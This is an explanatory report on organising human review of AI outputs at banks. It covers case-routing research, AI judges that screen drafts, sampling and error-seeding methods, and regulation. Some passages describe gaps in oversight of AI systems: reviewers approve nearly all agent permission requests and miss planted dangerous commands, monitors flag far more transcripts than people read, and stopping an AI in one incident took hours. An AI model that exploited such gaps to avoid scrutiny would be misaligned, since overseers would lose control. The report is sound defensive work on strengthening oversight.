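3. Give costly mistakes more weight in the training. In the central scenario, rejecting an honest customer cost 5.7% as much as accepting a fraudster, so one fraudulent application counted as much as about 18 honest ones.
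4. For each batch, such as a day's alerts, list the chance of a correct decision for every case with every possible decision-maker, including the AI. A solver then searches for the assignment with the highest total that keeps to each analyst's limit. On the researchers' computer, running it for more than a minute brought no significant improvement.

If its cases differ greatly in size, a bank should change the last step to multiply each probability by the amount at stake, as the formula at the start of this section does. The solver adds up only probabilities, so each case in the batch counts the same. Suppose the senior beats the junior by 10 percentage points on $1,000 credit cases and by 20 points on $200 document cases. The solver would assign her the document cases, although she would prevent $100 more in expected losses on a credit case and only $40 more on a document case.

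### Results with simulated analysts

Alves and colleagues tested DeCCaF on applications to open a bank account. An alert model flagged suspicious applications, and DeCCaF divided them among nine analysts and an AI classifier, giving each about a tenth. The table gives the weighted total of wrong decisions per 100 cases, with one missed fraud counted as 1. The "earlier method" trains a separate model for each analyst and, when the best analyst's quota is full, sends the case to the next best.

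| Honest applicants flagged | Cost of rejecting an honest applicant | Random assignment | Earlier method | DeCCaF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.011 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| 5% | 0.057 | 4.0 | 3.63 | 3.4 |
| 5% | 0.285 | 12.2 | 11.13 | 10.2 |
| 15% | 0.011 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| 15% | 0.057 | 3.5 | 3.55 | 3.19 |
| 15% | 0.285 | 6.0 | 5.23 | 4.85 |

The paper reports an average cost reduction of 8.4%, which roughly matches the gap between the last two columns. Compared with random assignment, the average reduction is about 13%. In the first row, DeCCaF beat random assignment in only 14 of 25 variations, which is no better than chance.

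In the fourth row, DeCCaF cut the cost by 15%, even though its predictions of which decisions an analyst would get right were worse than guessing in both scenarios where false alarms cost least. The gain probably came from choosing which cases to leave to the classifier. A bank could get that part of the benefit without modelling its analysts.

The nine analysts were computer simulations. Alves, Sampaio and colleagues (2023) explain in *FiFAR* why researchers use simulations. They found only two public datasets with enough information about individual reviewers. One has 4,374 chest X-rays, and the other has 1,471 tweets, with an average of 87 labels per person. FiFAR offers 50 simulated fraud analysts and a million artificial applications modelled on real ones. Some analysts rely heavily on the AI's score, some use few facts, and some wrongly reject older customers more often. The dataset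 also limits each analyst's cases per batch and makes some analysts absent, giving 300 test scenarios.

The researchers simulate each decision by flipping the correct answer with a probability given by a formula based on the application and the AI's score. Pattern-finding software has a fair chance of learning such a formula. Real analysts also tire, pick up new skills and have bad weeks. The work dates from 2023 and 2024. Nobody knows how much of the 8.4% would remain with real staff.

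### Tests with real people

Later research represents real reviewers more closely, but still imperfectly. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) used real people's labels for small photographs, but pooled them into three artificial "experts" and added noise. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) does not analyse missing data, changes in experts' behaviour or limits on their availability.

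*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) deals with reviewers whose accuracy changes during the day. It cites a study of 197 radiologists whose share of correct all-clears fell from 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning. It also identifies nine people in a photo-labelling project whose accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points between the first and second halves of a session, even though they passed the project's attention checks. The paper's router therefore uses whether the expert's recent decisions were right, and it beat a standard router that ignores time. The experts were again simulated, though some followed the accuracy curves of real labellers. A bank would struggle to use this method because it may not learn whether a reviewer's decision was right until months later.

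Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, did test real people. They had 226 online participants sort 150 pictures of galaxies as smooth or not smooth, without feedback. A deferral system had passed these pictures to humans. The share of smooth galaxies was 10%, 50% or 90%, depending on the participant. People got 72% of the smooth galaxies right when half the set was smooth, but only 62% when 90% was. They also did worse on non-smooth galaxies when those were in the majority.

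This is the opposite of the low-prevalence effect, in which people miss the rare items. Pesenti and colleagues suspect that participants expected a mixture and began to doubt themselves after a long run of identical answers, though this explanation comes from exploratory analysis. A bank reviewer who has correctly approved 40 files in a row might similarly start to reject good ones. Telling reviewers what mixture to expect is easy and may help. The result also undermines the assumption behind most routing software that a person's accuracy doesn't depend on which cases the software sends her.

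None of these studies divided live work among a team of real reviewers with limited time. Until a study does, a bank has better reason to use the simple arithmetic of the four-case example than to buy a system that predicts its staff's mistakes case by case.

### Letting an AI judge screen the work first

Another way to save reviewers' time is to have a second AI, often called a judge, reject bad drafts before people see them. *When to Screen, When to Bypass* (Lin and Zhang, March 2026) models this as a network of queues. An AI worker writes drafts, the judge may screen them, and a person must approve each one. If the judge or the person rejects a draft, it goes back to the AI worker.

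In their main example, 30% of drafts contain an error. The judge rejects 10% of the correct drafts and lets through 20% of the faulty ones. For every 100 drafts:

- Without the judge, people read 100 drafts and approve 70.
- With the judge, people read 69 drafts and approve 63. The judge has rejected 24 faulty drafts and 7 correct ones.

Screening raises the number of approvals per 100 human readings from 70 to 91. But it lowers the number per 100 drafts from 70 to 63, because the AI has to redo seven drafts that were fine. Screening also sends back 24 faulty drafts, but people would have rejected those anyway. Whether screening helps depends on whether the organisation is short of human readings or of drafts.

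The table uses the model's figures, with an hour as the unit of time. The AI can write 100 drafts an hour, the judge can screen 90, and each person can read 10.

| Reviewers | Approved per hour, no screening | Approved per hour, maximum screening | Best share to screen | Approved per hour at that share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 35 | 46 | 100% | 46 |
| 8 | 56 | 64 | 65% | 65 |
| 10 | 70 | 64 | 0% | 70 |

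With five reviewers, screening adds almost a third to output. With eight, the bank should have the judge screen only some of the drafts, because each correct draft it rejects has to be redone in place of a new one. With ten, the reviewers can read every draft, so screening only creates rework.

Most offices are probably in the first situation. They can buy more computing power when they run short of drafts, but they can't hire another credit officer the same day. The rework problem is more likely for agents that have to wait for slow software tests or a data service with a usage limit.

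A bank with several types of work also has to choose which to screen. Lin and Zhang compare a strict judge, which rejects 15% of correct drafts and passes 10% of faulty ones, with a lenient judge, which rejects 5% and passes 40%. Of the drafts that people read, 95% are correct after strict screening and 85% after lenient screening. A bank short of reviewers should therefore use the judge first on the type of work it judges strictly. If drafts are scarce, the bank should start with the type the judge treats leniently, because fewer of the rejections there are mistakes.

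In this model, reviewers catch every error. Real reviewers miss some, and they may miss a larger share once the judge has removed most of the faulty drafts. However, the benefit of screening is large enough to outweigh this. Of 50 unscreened drafts, 15 are faulty, and a reviewer who catches 70% of them misses 4.5. Of 50 screened drafts, about 4.3 are faulty, so she would release slightly fewer errors even if she caught none.

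In the researchers' simulations, the queues kept growing when the AI started new work whenever it was free, even with the best routing and no matter how many reviewers there were. The queues stayed short only when a limit on new work left room for returned drafts.

### Limiting the inflow

If demand still exceeds capacity, the most direct response is to send reviewers less work. Naito's August 2026 proposal for patent offices, courts and journals caps reviewers' total time, for example at 100 hours a week, and carries unfinished work over to the next week.

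Limiting review hours works better than limiting the number of outputs, because people respond to a limit on number by making each item bigger. When the European Patent Office introduced extra fees for patents with many claims in 2008, applicants filed fewer claims but kept the same breadth of protection. Patent descriptions have grown longer for two decades where applicants pay for claims but effectively not for length. A lending team with a quota of 20 proposals a week could put two loans into each proposal.

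A cap on hours protects the reviewers but doesn't shorten the queue. If 110 hours of work arrive each week and reviewers do 100, the backlog after ten weeks is 100 hours and a new file waits a week. The organisation must also restrict what enters the queue. Naito suggests an allowance for each submitter and a score that compares things a computer can count, such as pages and references, with the median for past submissions. Submitters would wait longer for submissions over the limits.

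A bank controls its own agents, so it could give each department a weekly budget of review hours and let the department decide which drafts to spend them on. A manager with 20 hours would have a reason to stop her agents from writing reports that nobody needs.

Naito estimated the benefit by drawing assumed growth rates at random 100,000 times. The proposal delayed overload by a median of three years compared with hiring and training alone. If submitters learned to get around the score within about six years, most draws showed no advantage. Even with the limits, half of the demand in the median draw exceeded capacity by the tenth year. These figures rest on assumptions because no institution has tried the whole scheme, but they suggest that limits only delay overload and that an organisation will eventually have to choose what not to review.

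### Delaying low-risk work

Low-risk files can wait while reviewers deal with urgent ones, provided that nobody uses the output in the meantime. An internal report can wait a week with little harm, but an interest rate that the bank is already charging needs prompt review because losses from a mistake grow until someone finds it.

*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically that the bar for sending a case to a person should rise as the queue gets longer. In its model, review is worthwhile only if the expected cost of the AI's error exceeds the cost of the review plus the cost of the delay that the case adds to the queue. In the earlier covenant summary example, a $60 review prevents $280 of losses. Suppose each hour of delay costs $5 and the reviewer finishes one summary an hour. With ten summaries waiting, review and delay cost $115, so the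 bank should add the new one to the queue. With more than 43 waiting, they cost more than $280, so the bank should release the summary unread or find another check. The true cut-off is lower, because each summary also delays any that arrive later.

If urgent work always goes first and there is always more of it, the low-risk files never get reviewed. The bank then has a policy of not reviewing them that nobody chose. It would do better to decide openly not to review them all, and to review a random sample instead.

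### How many low-risk outputs to sample

The number of outputs reviewed matters more than the percentage reviewed. Suppose a fault affects a share q of outputs, and a reviewer recognises it in a share d of the faulty ones she reads. To have a 95% chance of finding the fault, she must read about 3 / (q × d) outputs. If the fault affects 1% of emails and she recognises it 70% of the time, she must read about 430 emails. This is less than half a percent of 100,000 emails but more than a fifth of 2,000, so a rule such as "check 5% of everything" checks more outputs than necessary in large processes and too few in small ones.

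To decide how many to read each day, the bank can balance the cost of reading against the cost of finding a fault late. If s is the number sampled each day, the total cost is lowest when

s = √(r × F / (c × q × d))

where r is the number of new faults per day, F is the daily loss while a fault lasts, and c is the cost of one check. Suppose the bank sends 5,000 emails a day, and once in 200 days a fault appears that spoils 5% of them at $50 each. Then r is 0.005 and F is $12,500. With checks at $3 and a detection rate of 70%, the bank should read about 24 emails a day, or 0.5%. That costs $73 a day, and the expected loss from faults that nobody has yet found is also $73 a day.

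Rough guesses are good enough because the formula takes a square root. If faults are four times as common as guessed, the right number of emails to read a day only doubles. The formula assumes that the reviewer recognises a new fault from one example. If she needs three, she should read about 42 emails a day.

### Why some cases must be random

An organisation that reviews only the outputs it considers risky can't discover that it is wrong about the others. Suppose 10% of one type of letter contain errors. There is a 35% chance that the first ten letters a reviewer reads are all correct (0.9^10). If the organisation then decides these letters are safe and stops reviewing them, it gets no more evidence and may never correct the mistake.

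Saketos and colleagues address this by treating the AI as less reliable than its record suggests until there is enough evidence. With their main experimental settings, the algorithm would act as if the AI could be right only 27% of the time after ten correct answers out of ten, and 98.7% of the time after 1,000 out of 1,000. Reviewers therefore keep checking a new type of work even after a few lucky results. But the algorithm assumes that the AI's reliability never changes, so it can eventually stop checking. A bank whose supplier updates the model every few months would need to continue checking after that point.

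The bank should therefore draw random cases from every tier, including outputs with the highest confidence scores, and keep doing so indefinitely. It should estimate its overall error rate from these cases alone, since the files a router picks for review contain more errors than usual. Setting aside 5% of reviewers' time for random cases reduces the prevented loss by less than 5%, because the cases dropped to make room are the least valuable on the list.

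### Thin records and hard cases

Assignment depends on knowing each reviewer's detection rate, and most organisations have little data on it. The simulated analysts in the DeCCaF test each had about 2,900 past decisions, including 160 to 330 frauds. When Alves and colleagues trained their system on less data, it performed noticeably worse. Someone who reviews ten covenant summaries a day sees only about 50 errors in a year. If she catches 35 of them, her true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 83%, and even that estimate requires the bank to find the 15 errors she missed.

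A good assignment often doesn't need precise figures. In the four-case example, assigning the senior to credit is the best choice unless the junior catches more than 89% of credit errors. The bank estimated 50%, so its estimate could be 39 points too low and the assignment would still be best. For a new reviewer, the bank can start with her team's average catch rate and move towards her own results as they come in.

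The way cases are assigned can also make the records misleading. Suppose the senior catches 90% of errors in ordinary files and 60% in very hard ones, while the junior catches 75% in ordinary files. If the senior reviews only very hard files and the junior only ordinary ones, their recorded rates will be 60% and 75%. A manager who sets bonuses by these rates will punish the better reviewer, and software that ignores difficulty may start sending the hard files to the junior. Alves and colleagues recommend occasionally giving everyone randomly chosen cases, so that the organisation can compare people on the same kind of work and retrain the system. Hard files also take longer, so the bank should measure a reviewer's capacity in hours rather than files.

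### Trainees and predictable queues

Assigning cases only to prevent the most losses today can hurt the bank later. If the junior only gets document cases, she won't learn to review credit, and the bank will lack a skilled credit reviewer when the senior leaves. Each time the two swap a case for practice, the bank prevents $390 less in losses. Suppose 20 such swaps, which cost $7,800 in total, raise the junior's detection rate on credit from 50% to 70%. When the senior is away, the junior can then take both credit cases and prevent $400 more a day than before. The bank recovers the $7,800 after about 20 days of the senior's absence, or roughly one year's holiday. A cheaper option is to have the junior review old credit files whose errors the bank already knows. This takes only her time, and she can find out immediately what she missed.

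Reviewers also learn what the router tends to send them. A junior who gets only low-risk files will soon expect to find no errors, and a senior who gets only flagged files may treat the flag as proof of a problem. Mixing in unlabelled random cases makes both queues harder to predict. The bank could also hide why a file was sent until the reviewer has read it once, though she would then lack useful guidance on her first reading.

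The people who submit work can exploit a predictable system too. If loan officers know that a lenient colleague reviews everything on Friday afternoons, some will hold their weakest proposals until then. When several available reviewers have similar detection rates for a type of case, the bank can choose among them at random with almost no drop in detection.

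## Testing whether reviewers catch errors

A reviewer with a high approval rate may be checking carefully or not checking at all, as the example of an agent's permission requests showed. Knowing how often the work contains errors can help distinguish the two. Suppose a reviewer approves 99% of covenant summaries and sends back 1%. If 1% of the summaries contain an error, she may have caught every one. If 5% do, she has caught at most a fifth of them.

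The share of outputs she sends back is

p × d + (1 − p) × f

where f is the share of correct outputs that she sends back by mistake. Her detection rate therefore can't be higher than the share she sends back divided by p. To estimate p, the bank can have an expert carefully check a random sample of AI drafts before they reach her. If 20 of 400 drafts contain an error, the true rate is probably between 3.3% and 7.6%. A reviewer who sends back 1% then catches less than a third of the errors, even at the low end of that range.

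*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) proposes a stricter rule, under which someone who never overrides a machine known to make errors isn't reviewing. This rule is unfair to people with short records. If one payment in 1,000 is wrong, a careful reviewer has an 82% chance of seeing no errors in her first 200. Frequent corrections don't prove good review, so *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends reading individual cases as well as the numbers.

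### Published detection rates

The clearest published figure comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which reports that users approve 97% of the coding agent's requests for permission to run a command.

To test how carefully people read such requests, the company had a research vendor hire 1,053 testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. An automated check called auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

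Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people, and those who reached 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest. The testers also weren't risking their own code, and Anthropic published the results to justify making auto mode the default. The results cover only dangerous commands, so they don't show how many safe ones auto mode would have blocked.

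No organisation seems to have published a detection rate for its own staff reviewing AI work. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) report in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* that nobody has run a test of the people who review what AI companies' automated monitors flag, or shared the results. OpenAI lists reliability standards for its human reviewers as future work.

### How to seed errors

A bank can measure its own reviewers by putting known errors into their queue:

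1. Choose errors that the AI really makes, covering each type of error and each risk tier. For a brief on company results, *Counting the Bandages* (2026) used figures from the wrong period, year-to-date totals in place of quarterly ones, another company's figures, transposed digits and a margin calculated from the wrong number. Past errors are another good source.
2. Put each error into a copy of a real output, at an unpredictable time and with nothing in the file name or format to give it away.
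3. Make sure it can't take effect. The release software should refuse anything on a list of seeds, and someone should confirm every day that all the seeds have come back out. In Anthropic's test, only the text on the screen changed, so approving the command did nothing dangerous.
4. Record whether the reviewer found the planted error. If she rejects the file for some other reason, she hasn't caught it.
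5. Tell her the result straight away, then give her the original output to review. Otherwise the test could let a real file go out unread.

The seeded errors should include omissions, which are hard for people to spot and which AI reviewers can also miss. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. The best system caught 71 errors, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions. A bank can seed an omission by deleting a true statement from a correct summary, such as the one about the amended debt ceiling.

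If a filter decides which outputs people see, seeds added after that step test only the reviewer. Suppose the filter passes on 60% of errors and the reviewer catches 70% of those. The whole process then catches 42% of errors, but testing the reviewer alone would give 70%. For this reason, Pistillo and colleagues want AI companies to spread seeds across all agent activity. At Anthropic, monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week and people read about 50.

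### Projected threats at airports

Airports have long used seeded errors to test baggage screeners. Threat image projection inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag, typically for 1% to 4% of bags. When the screener presses the alarm button, the system immediately shows whether the item was a projection. If it was, she inspects the bag again without it. European Union rules require additional training for screeners who score below a set threshold.

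Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million projections shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They compared screeners' scores on these projections with their results in 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher had almost 50% higher odds of finding the real item.

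However, screeners found only 79% of the real items, a smaller share than of the projected ones. Buser and colleagues therefore consider the scores useful for comparing people or periods, but not for estimating how many real threats screeners catch. A bank should treat seeded scores the same way, since reviewers may catch a smaller share of real errors than of seeded ones.

Seeding may also improve detection. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had 32 students search screens of letters for a rare T or O. The students found 68.0% of the targets in ordinary sessions and 75.6% in sessions with added seeds, without raising more false alarms. The benefit seems to come from making targets appear more common, rather than from feedback alone.

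But in another of their experiments, seeding only one of the two letters did not help students find the other. Eye tracking suggested that students looked first at shapes resembling the letter they saw most often in the seeds. If a bank seeds only wrong figures, its reviewers might therefore get better at checking figures but not at noticing a missing amendment. Seeds made up a quarter of the screens in the sessions that had them, far more than a bank would use, so the effect in an office may be smaller.

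### Objections to seeding

Reviewers may learn to recognise fake test items. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) asked 51 professional screeners to rate 600 projected images. The screeners judged 34% to have a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a bomb that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe. The figure was 65% for items projected onto loose belongings in a tray, compared with 8% for items projected into bags.

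These flaws don't seem to inflate the scores much. *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025) reports a later experiment with 83 screeners. It estimates that screeners at the airport would miss 12.8% of projected threats, rather than 11.7%, if none of the items were oddly aligned. It is harder to rule out that familiarity with the images inflates scores. Average scores at the airport that Buser and colleagues studied rose over the four years, either because screeners improved or because they had seen some of the images before. A bank can reduce this problem by retiring any seed that nearly everyone catches.

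Staff may also feel that their employer is spying on them, and some airports reward or penalise screeners for their scores. A bank can tell everyone that seeded errors exist without revealing where they are. Scores will then probably overstate everyday performance because, as Pistillo and colleagues note, people behave differently when they suspect a test. It is reasonable to accept this distortion to avoid secrecy, especially since a reviewer looking for seeded errors may find real ones too.

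Seeds distort a reviewer's sense of how common errors are. If 0.5% of summaries contain a real error and the bank seeds another 2%, four out of five errors she meets are fake. Seeding is partly meant to raise her expectations, because people miss more errors when errors are rare. But she may stop taking errors seriously if most of them turn out to be tests. Buser and colleagues describe a related danger, in which a screener learns that a suspicious item isn't a projection and wrongly concludes that the bag is safe. If the bank later stops seeding, it shouldn't assume that the detection rate it measured will last.

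### How many seeds a score needs

*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports a small hospital test in which one AI draft described a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians removed the false statement, and the least experienced left it in. The observed detection rate was 83%, but with only six physicians, the true rate for such errors could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%.

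If a reviewer catches a share s of n seeds, the usual formula for a 95% interval (Wilson's) is

(s + z²/2n ± z × √(s(1 − s)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

The table applies it to reviewers who all catch 90% of their seeds.

| Seeds caught | 95% interval for the detection rate |
|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 60% to 98% |
| 27 of 30 | 74% to 97% |
| 90 of 100 | 83% to 94% |
| 270 of 300 | 86% to 93% |

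Thirty seeds are too few to rank people. If one reviewer catches 27 and another catches 22, the difference could easily be luck. The bank would need about 60 seeds per reviewer to reliably distinguish a true catch rate of 90% from one of 70%. Buser and colleagues similarly found in the airport data that about 100 projections per screener gave a rough indication of who was better. For decisions with consequences, such as compulsory retraining, they recommend a higher standard, which took 214 projections on average.

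A reviewer who reads ten summaries a day, 2% of them seeded with an error, sees one seeded error a week and needs 30 weeks to see 30. For work this slow, the bank should probably score the team as a whole on each type of error and use individual results only for feedback.

Fewer seeds are enough when the decision is simpler. With the earlier figures, for instance, reviewing a covenant summary pays for itself if the reviewer catches more than 15% of errors. If a team catches 12 of 30 seeds, its true rate is probably between 25% and 58%. That is a poor result, but the whole range is above 15%, so the review is worth keeping, provided that reviewers do about as well on real errors.

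### Rechecking approved work

Seeded errors test only whether reviewers catch the kinds of errors that somebody thought to plant. To find other kinds, the bank can have an expert recheck a random sample of outputs that reviewers approved. If the expert finds no errors in 300 outputs, the error rate among approved outputs is below about 1% with 95% confidence, because a rate of 1% would produce a sample with no errors only 4.9% of the time (0.99^300). For other sample sizes with no errors, the upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of outputs checked.

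This assumes the expert misses nothing. If she catches 70% of the remaining errors, the limit rises to about 1.4%. The recheck should also be independent.

A 1% limit on the error rate can be reassuring for emails but nearly worthless for payments. If 0.1% of payments are wrong before review, a sample of 300 has a 74% chance of containing no errors even if nobody reviewed them. The bank therefore needs to plant errors to test whether its payment checkers catch them.

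For more common errors, rechecking approved work can give a rough estimate of the detection rate. Suppose reviewers find nine errors in 1,000 summaries, and an expert finds three more in a random 300 of the 991 they approved. That suggests the reviewers missed about ten errors in total and caught about 47%. But three errors are very little evidence, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 24% to 73%.

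### Other signs of careful or careless review

Time per case is useful mainly when the bank compares it with the length of the file. A 40-page agreement has perhaps 16,000 words, which take about an hour to read. If a reviewer spends two minutes on every file, whether it has five pages or 50, she isn't reading the long ones. She can disguise this by leaving files open while she does something else, so a very short time is much better evidence that she didn't read a file than a long time is that she did.

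Override rates are useful only when compared with the AI's error rate and among reviewers who receive similar cases. A reviewer who knows her manager is counting overrides can raise her rate by making trivial edits, so the bank should count only changes to facts or decisions and read some of the reasons reviewers give for them.

When two people review the same files without seeing each other's answers, their disagreements can be used to estimate how much each one misses. If one finds a errors, the other finds b, and m of these are found by both, a standard estimate of the total number of errors is a × b / m. Suppose 5,000 summaries contain 100 errors, half easy and half hard as in the earlier example. Each reviewer finds 70, including 55 that both find. The formula gives a total of 89. Together they found 85 different errors, so the formula implies that they missed about four, but they actually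 missed 15. The estimate is too low because both reviewers tend to miss the hard errors. If they compare notes, their lists overlap more and the estimate falls further.

Queue age, or how long the oldest files have been waiting, can provide an early warning that reviewers have too much work, before errors start to get through. But reviewers can lower it by approving old files without reading them, so a queue that suddenly shrinks is worth investigating if nobody has added staff or reduced the number of incoming files.

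Waiting time is also only part of the delay. Pistillo and colleagues separate the time until a monitor flags a problem, the time until a person looks at it and the time until someone fixes it. In an incident that OpenAI disclosed, the monitor flagged the problem within 15 minutes and a person looked at it three minutes later, but stopping the AI took another two and a half hours. They calculate that an incident with 5,000 flags would take years to clear at 50 reviews a week, though a company could presumably review flags faster in an emergency.

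Errors that customers or reconciliation find later are the most direct evidence of what reviewers miss. Because of the delay, the bank should count them by the date of the review rather than the date of discovery. The count is incomplete for the same reason as appeals, and also because people hurt by an error may not know how to complain or may fear the consequences. A department can also lower the count by making it harder to complain.

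The consultant Leigh Coney suggests in American Banker that reviewers also rate their confidence before and after checking the AI's work. High confidence with low accuracy suggests that they trust the AI too much. Reviewers can game this by always giving a middling rating.

### Capacity thresholds

Reid and colleagues' August 2026 framework for the Australian government turns several of these indicators into a rule. An organisation sets the maximum review load each reviewer can sustain in each risk tier over a given period. It then tracks queue age, approvals per hour, time per case, escalations, overrides and the detection rate for seeded errors. If the load exceeds the limit, the system must slow down, pause low-priority agents or get more reviewers.

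The framework doesn't set workload limits, but a bank can find them by seeding errors at different workloads. Suppose a reviewer catches 75% of seeded errors when she reads 10 summaries a day, 72% at 20 and 45% at 30. Multiplying each workload by its detection rate gives 7.5, 14.4 and 13.5, so she catches fewer errors in total at 30 summaries a day than at 20. Her limit for this tier should be close to 20. The bank would need about 50 seeded errors at each of the two higher workloads to be reasonably sure of the difference.

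Reid and colleagues suggest another way to measure the effect of workload. The organisation takes past cases, including near misses, and gives people plenty of time to establish the right answers. It then puts the same cases into the normal queue and counts how many errors reviewers catch. The gap can be large. In *Counting the Bandages*, an AI reviewer caught a third of the seeded errors when it could look up one figure in each brief, and all of them when it could look up nine.

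Reid and colleagues also propose asking reviewers to reconstruct a finished job that several agents shared. The reviewer explains what happened, what evidence the agents used and where a person could have stepped in. If she can't, she probably couldn't have stopped a mistake at the time.

### Near misses, loss records and key risk indicators

Banks can extend their existing routines for learning from errors to AI review. Near-miss reports, for example, cover errors that loss records leave out. If a checker approves a wrong payment but reconciliation catches it before the money leaves, the bank records no loss, even though the checker missed the error. Citigroup's internal count of near misses above $1 billion is useful for the same reason.

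A rise in near-miss reports may mean that review is getting worse or that staff are more willing to report. If a manager sets a target for fewer reports, staff will probably report less often while the number of errors stays the same.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes a log for AI companies that would also suit a bank. For each AI output, staff would record what kind of human review it had, how much AI helped with the review, how serious any defects were and when they were found. Suppose the log for one quarter contains 40 errors: 24 found by reviewers, 12 by later checks before release and four by customers. Reviewers then caught at most 60% of the errors, since some may still be undiscovered.

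A key risk indicator is a number that a bank tracks because it may give warning of losses, usually with a limit that triggers action. For covenant summaries, the bank might investigate if the oldest file has waited more than two days or if a reviewer catches less than 60% of the errors seeded in her work. The second limit would produce some false alarms. With 30 seeded errors, a reviewer whose true catch rate is 70% has about an 8% chance of scoring below 60%, so a bank with 20 such reviewers should expect one or two to fall below the limit by chance each time it tests them. The bank should seed more errors and talk to the reviewer before it draws conclusions about her.

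### Using the results

A measured detection rate can change which tier an output belongs in. Suppose seeding shows that the full check in the earlier tier table catches only 35% of errors, rather than 70%. The potential loss at which a full check becomes better than a glance then rises from about $7,100 to $57,000. The bank should either give most of these outputs a glance or find out why the full check misses so many errors.

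Results for each type of error help with the second option. If reviewers catch 90% of wrong figures but only 10% of omissions, more training on figures would be a waste. A list of every amendment in the folder would probably help more. If only one reviewer misses legal errors, the bank can send her fewer unusual agreements while she practises on old files.

After each change, the bank should seed the same types of error again, using new examples. Thirty seeded errors before the change and 30 after are enough to confirm a large improvement, such as a rise in the catch rate from 35% to 70%. Confirming a rise from 60% to 70% would take about 350 each time, so the bank may have to judge small improvements by whether the change makes sense and what it costs.

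## Rules on human review, and the case for relying on other controls

Financial regulators mostly tell banks to match human review to risk and leave the details to them. The Financial Stability Board made the most detailed suggestions in its June 2026 draft, under the heading "Sound Practice 10". It proposes several ways for a bank to make sure that reviewers have the ability, authority and incentive to intervene:

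- Judge reviewers by the quality of their decisions.
- Have staff who did not design or develop the system monitor it after release.
- Document who is responsible at each stage.
- Track when people override the AI, and use the patterns to improve both the AI and the review.
- Investigate when people approve everything an agent recommends, or override it so often that something seems wrong with the agent.

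Besides human approval or dual authorisation for large payments, the draft suggests keeping agents out of the payment system, so that a person has to execute each transaction.

The Board published its final report on October 15, 2026. The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026) reports that the Board strengthened its advice on agents, calling for more intensive human oversight of higher-risk uses and clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must ask for approval. The Board also dropped a suggestion that banks treat agents as "synthetic employees" and warned that agents may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. A bank might raise an employee's approval limit after a year of good work, but an agent's good record may be a weaker guide to what it will do with an unfamiliar instruction.

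The practices remain voluntary. The main US guidance on models, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), is also voluntary and doesn't cover generative AI. Known as SR 26-2, it was issued with two other bank regulators in April to replace the 2011 guidance, SR 11-7, and applies mainly to banks with over $30 billion in assets. It ties the effort a bank puts into checking a model to the model's materiality, which depends on the model's purpose and how much its output affects business decisions. If a model is immaterial, the bank may only need to list it and monitor its performance.

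SR 26-2 also calls for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by experts who have enough knowledge, independence and influence to get a model changed. A reviewer of AI outputs needs similar qualities, but these experts examine the model rather than each output.

A footnote in the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because they are new and changing quickly. If a bank uses a statistical model to score loan applicants and a language model to write credit proposals, the guidance covers only the scoring model. The Federal Reserve tells the bank to rely on its own risk management for the language model. Regulators won't criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, though they can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

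By May, the three regulators were preparing a request for information on how banks should manage the risks of AI models, according to Shaping Tomorrow's *After Human-in-the-Loop* (2026). Such a request collects comments but doesn't change the rules. One of the three, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, still wanted "human oversight embedded in workflows". US banks know that a regulator expects human oversight, but SR 26-2 doesn't help them decide how much oversight a language model needs.

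In November 2025, Singapore's central bank proposed broader guidelines, which cover generative AI and agents. Institutions would assess each use by its impact, its complexity and how much they rely on the AI.

### Laws that define human involvement

The EU AI Act sets binding duties for uses it classes as high-risk, which include judging a person's creditworthiness but not a company's. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that overseers can understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, reverse an output and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article sets a minimum detection rate or time per case, though a regulator could argue that a reviewer given four minutes for a file that takes twenty lacks the necessary support.

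These duties were set to apply from August 2026. EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them to December 2, 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and biometric identification, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

Article 14 also sets a rule for systems that identify people remotely, for example by matching a face in a crowd with a watchlist. The organisation can't act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Other laws can waive this rule for policing and border control where lawmakers consider it disproportionate.

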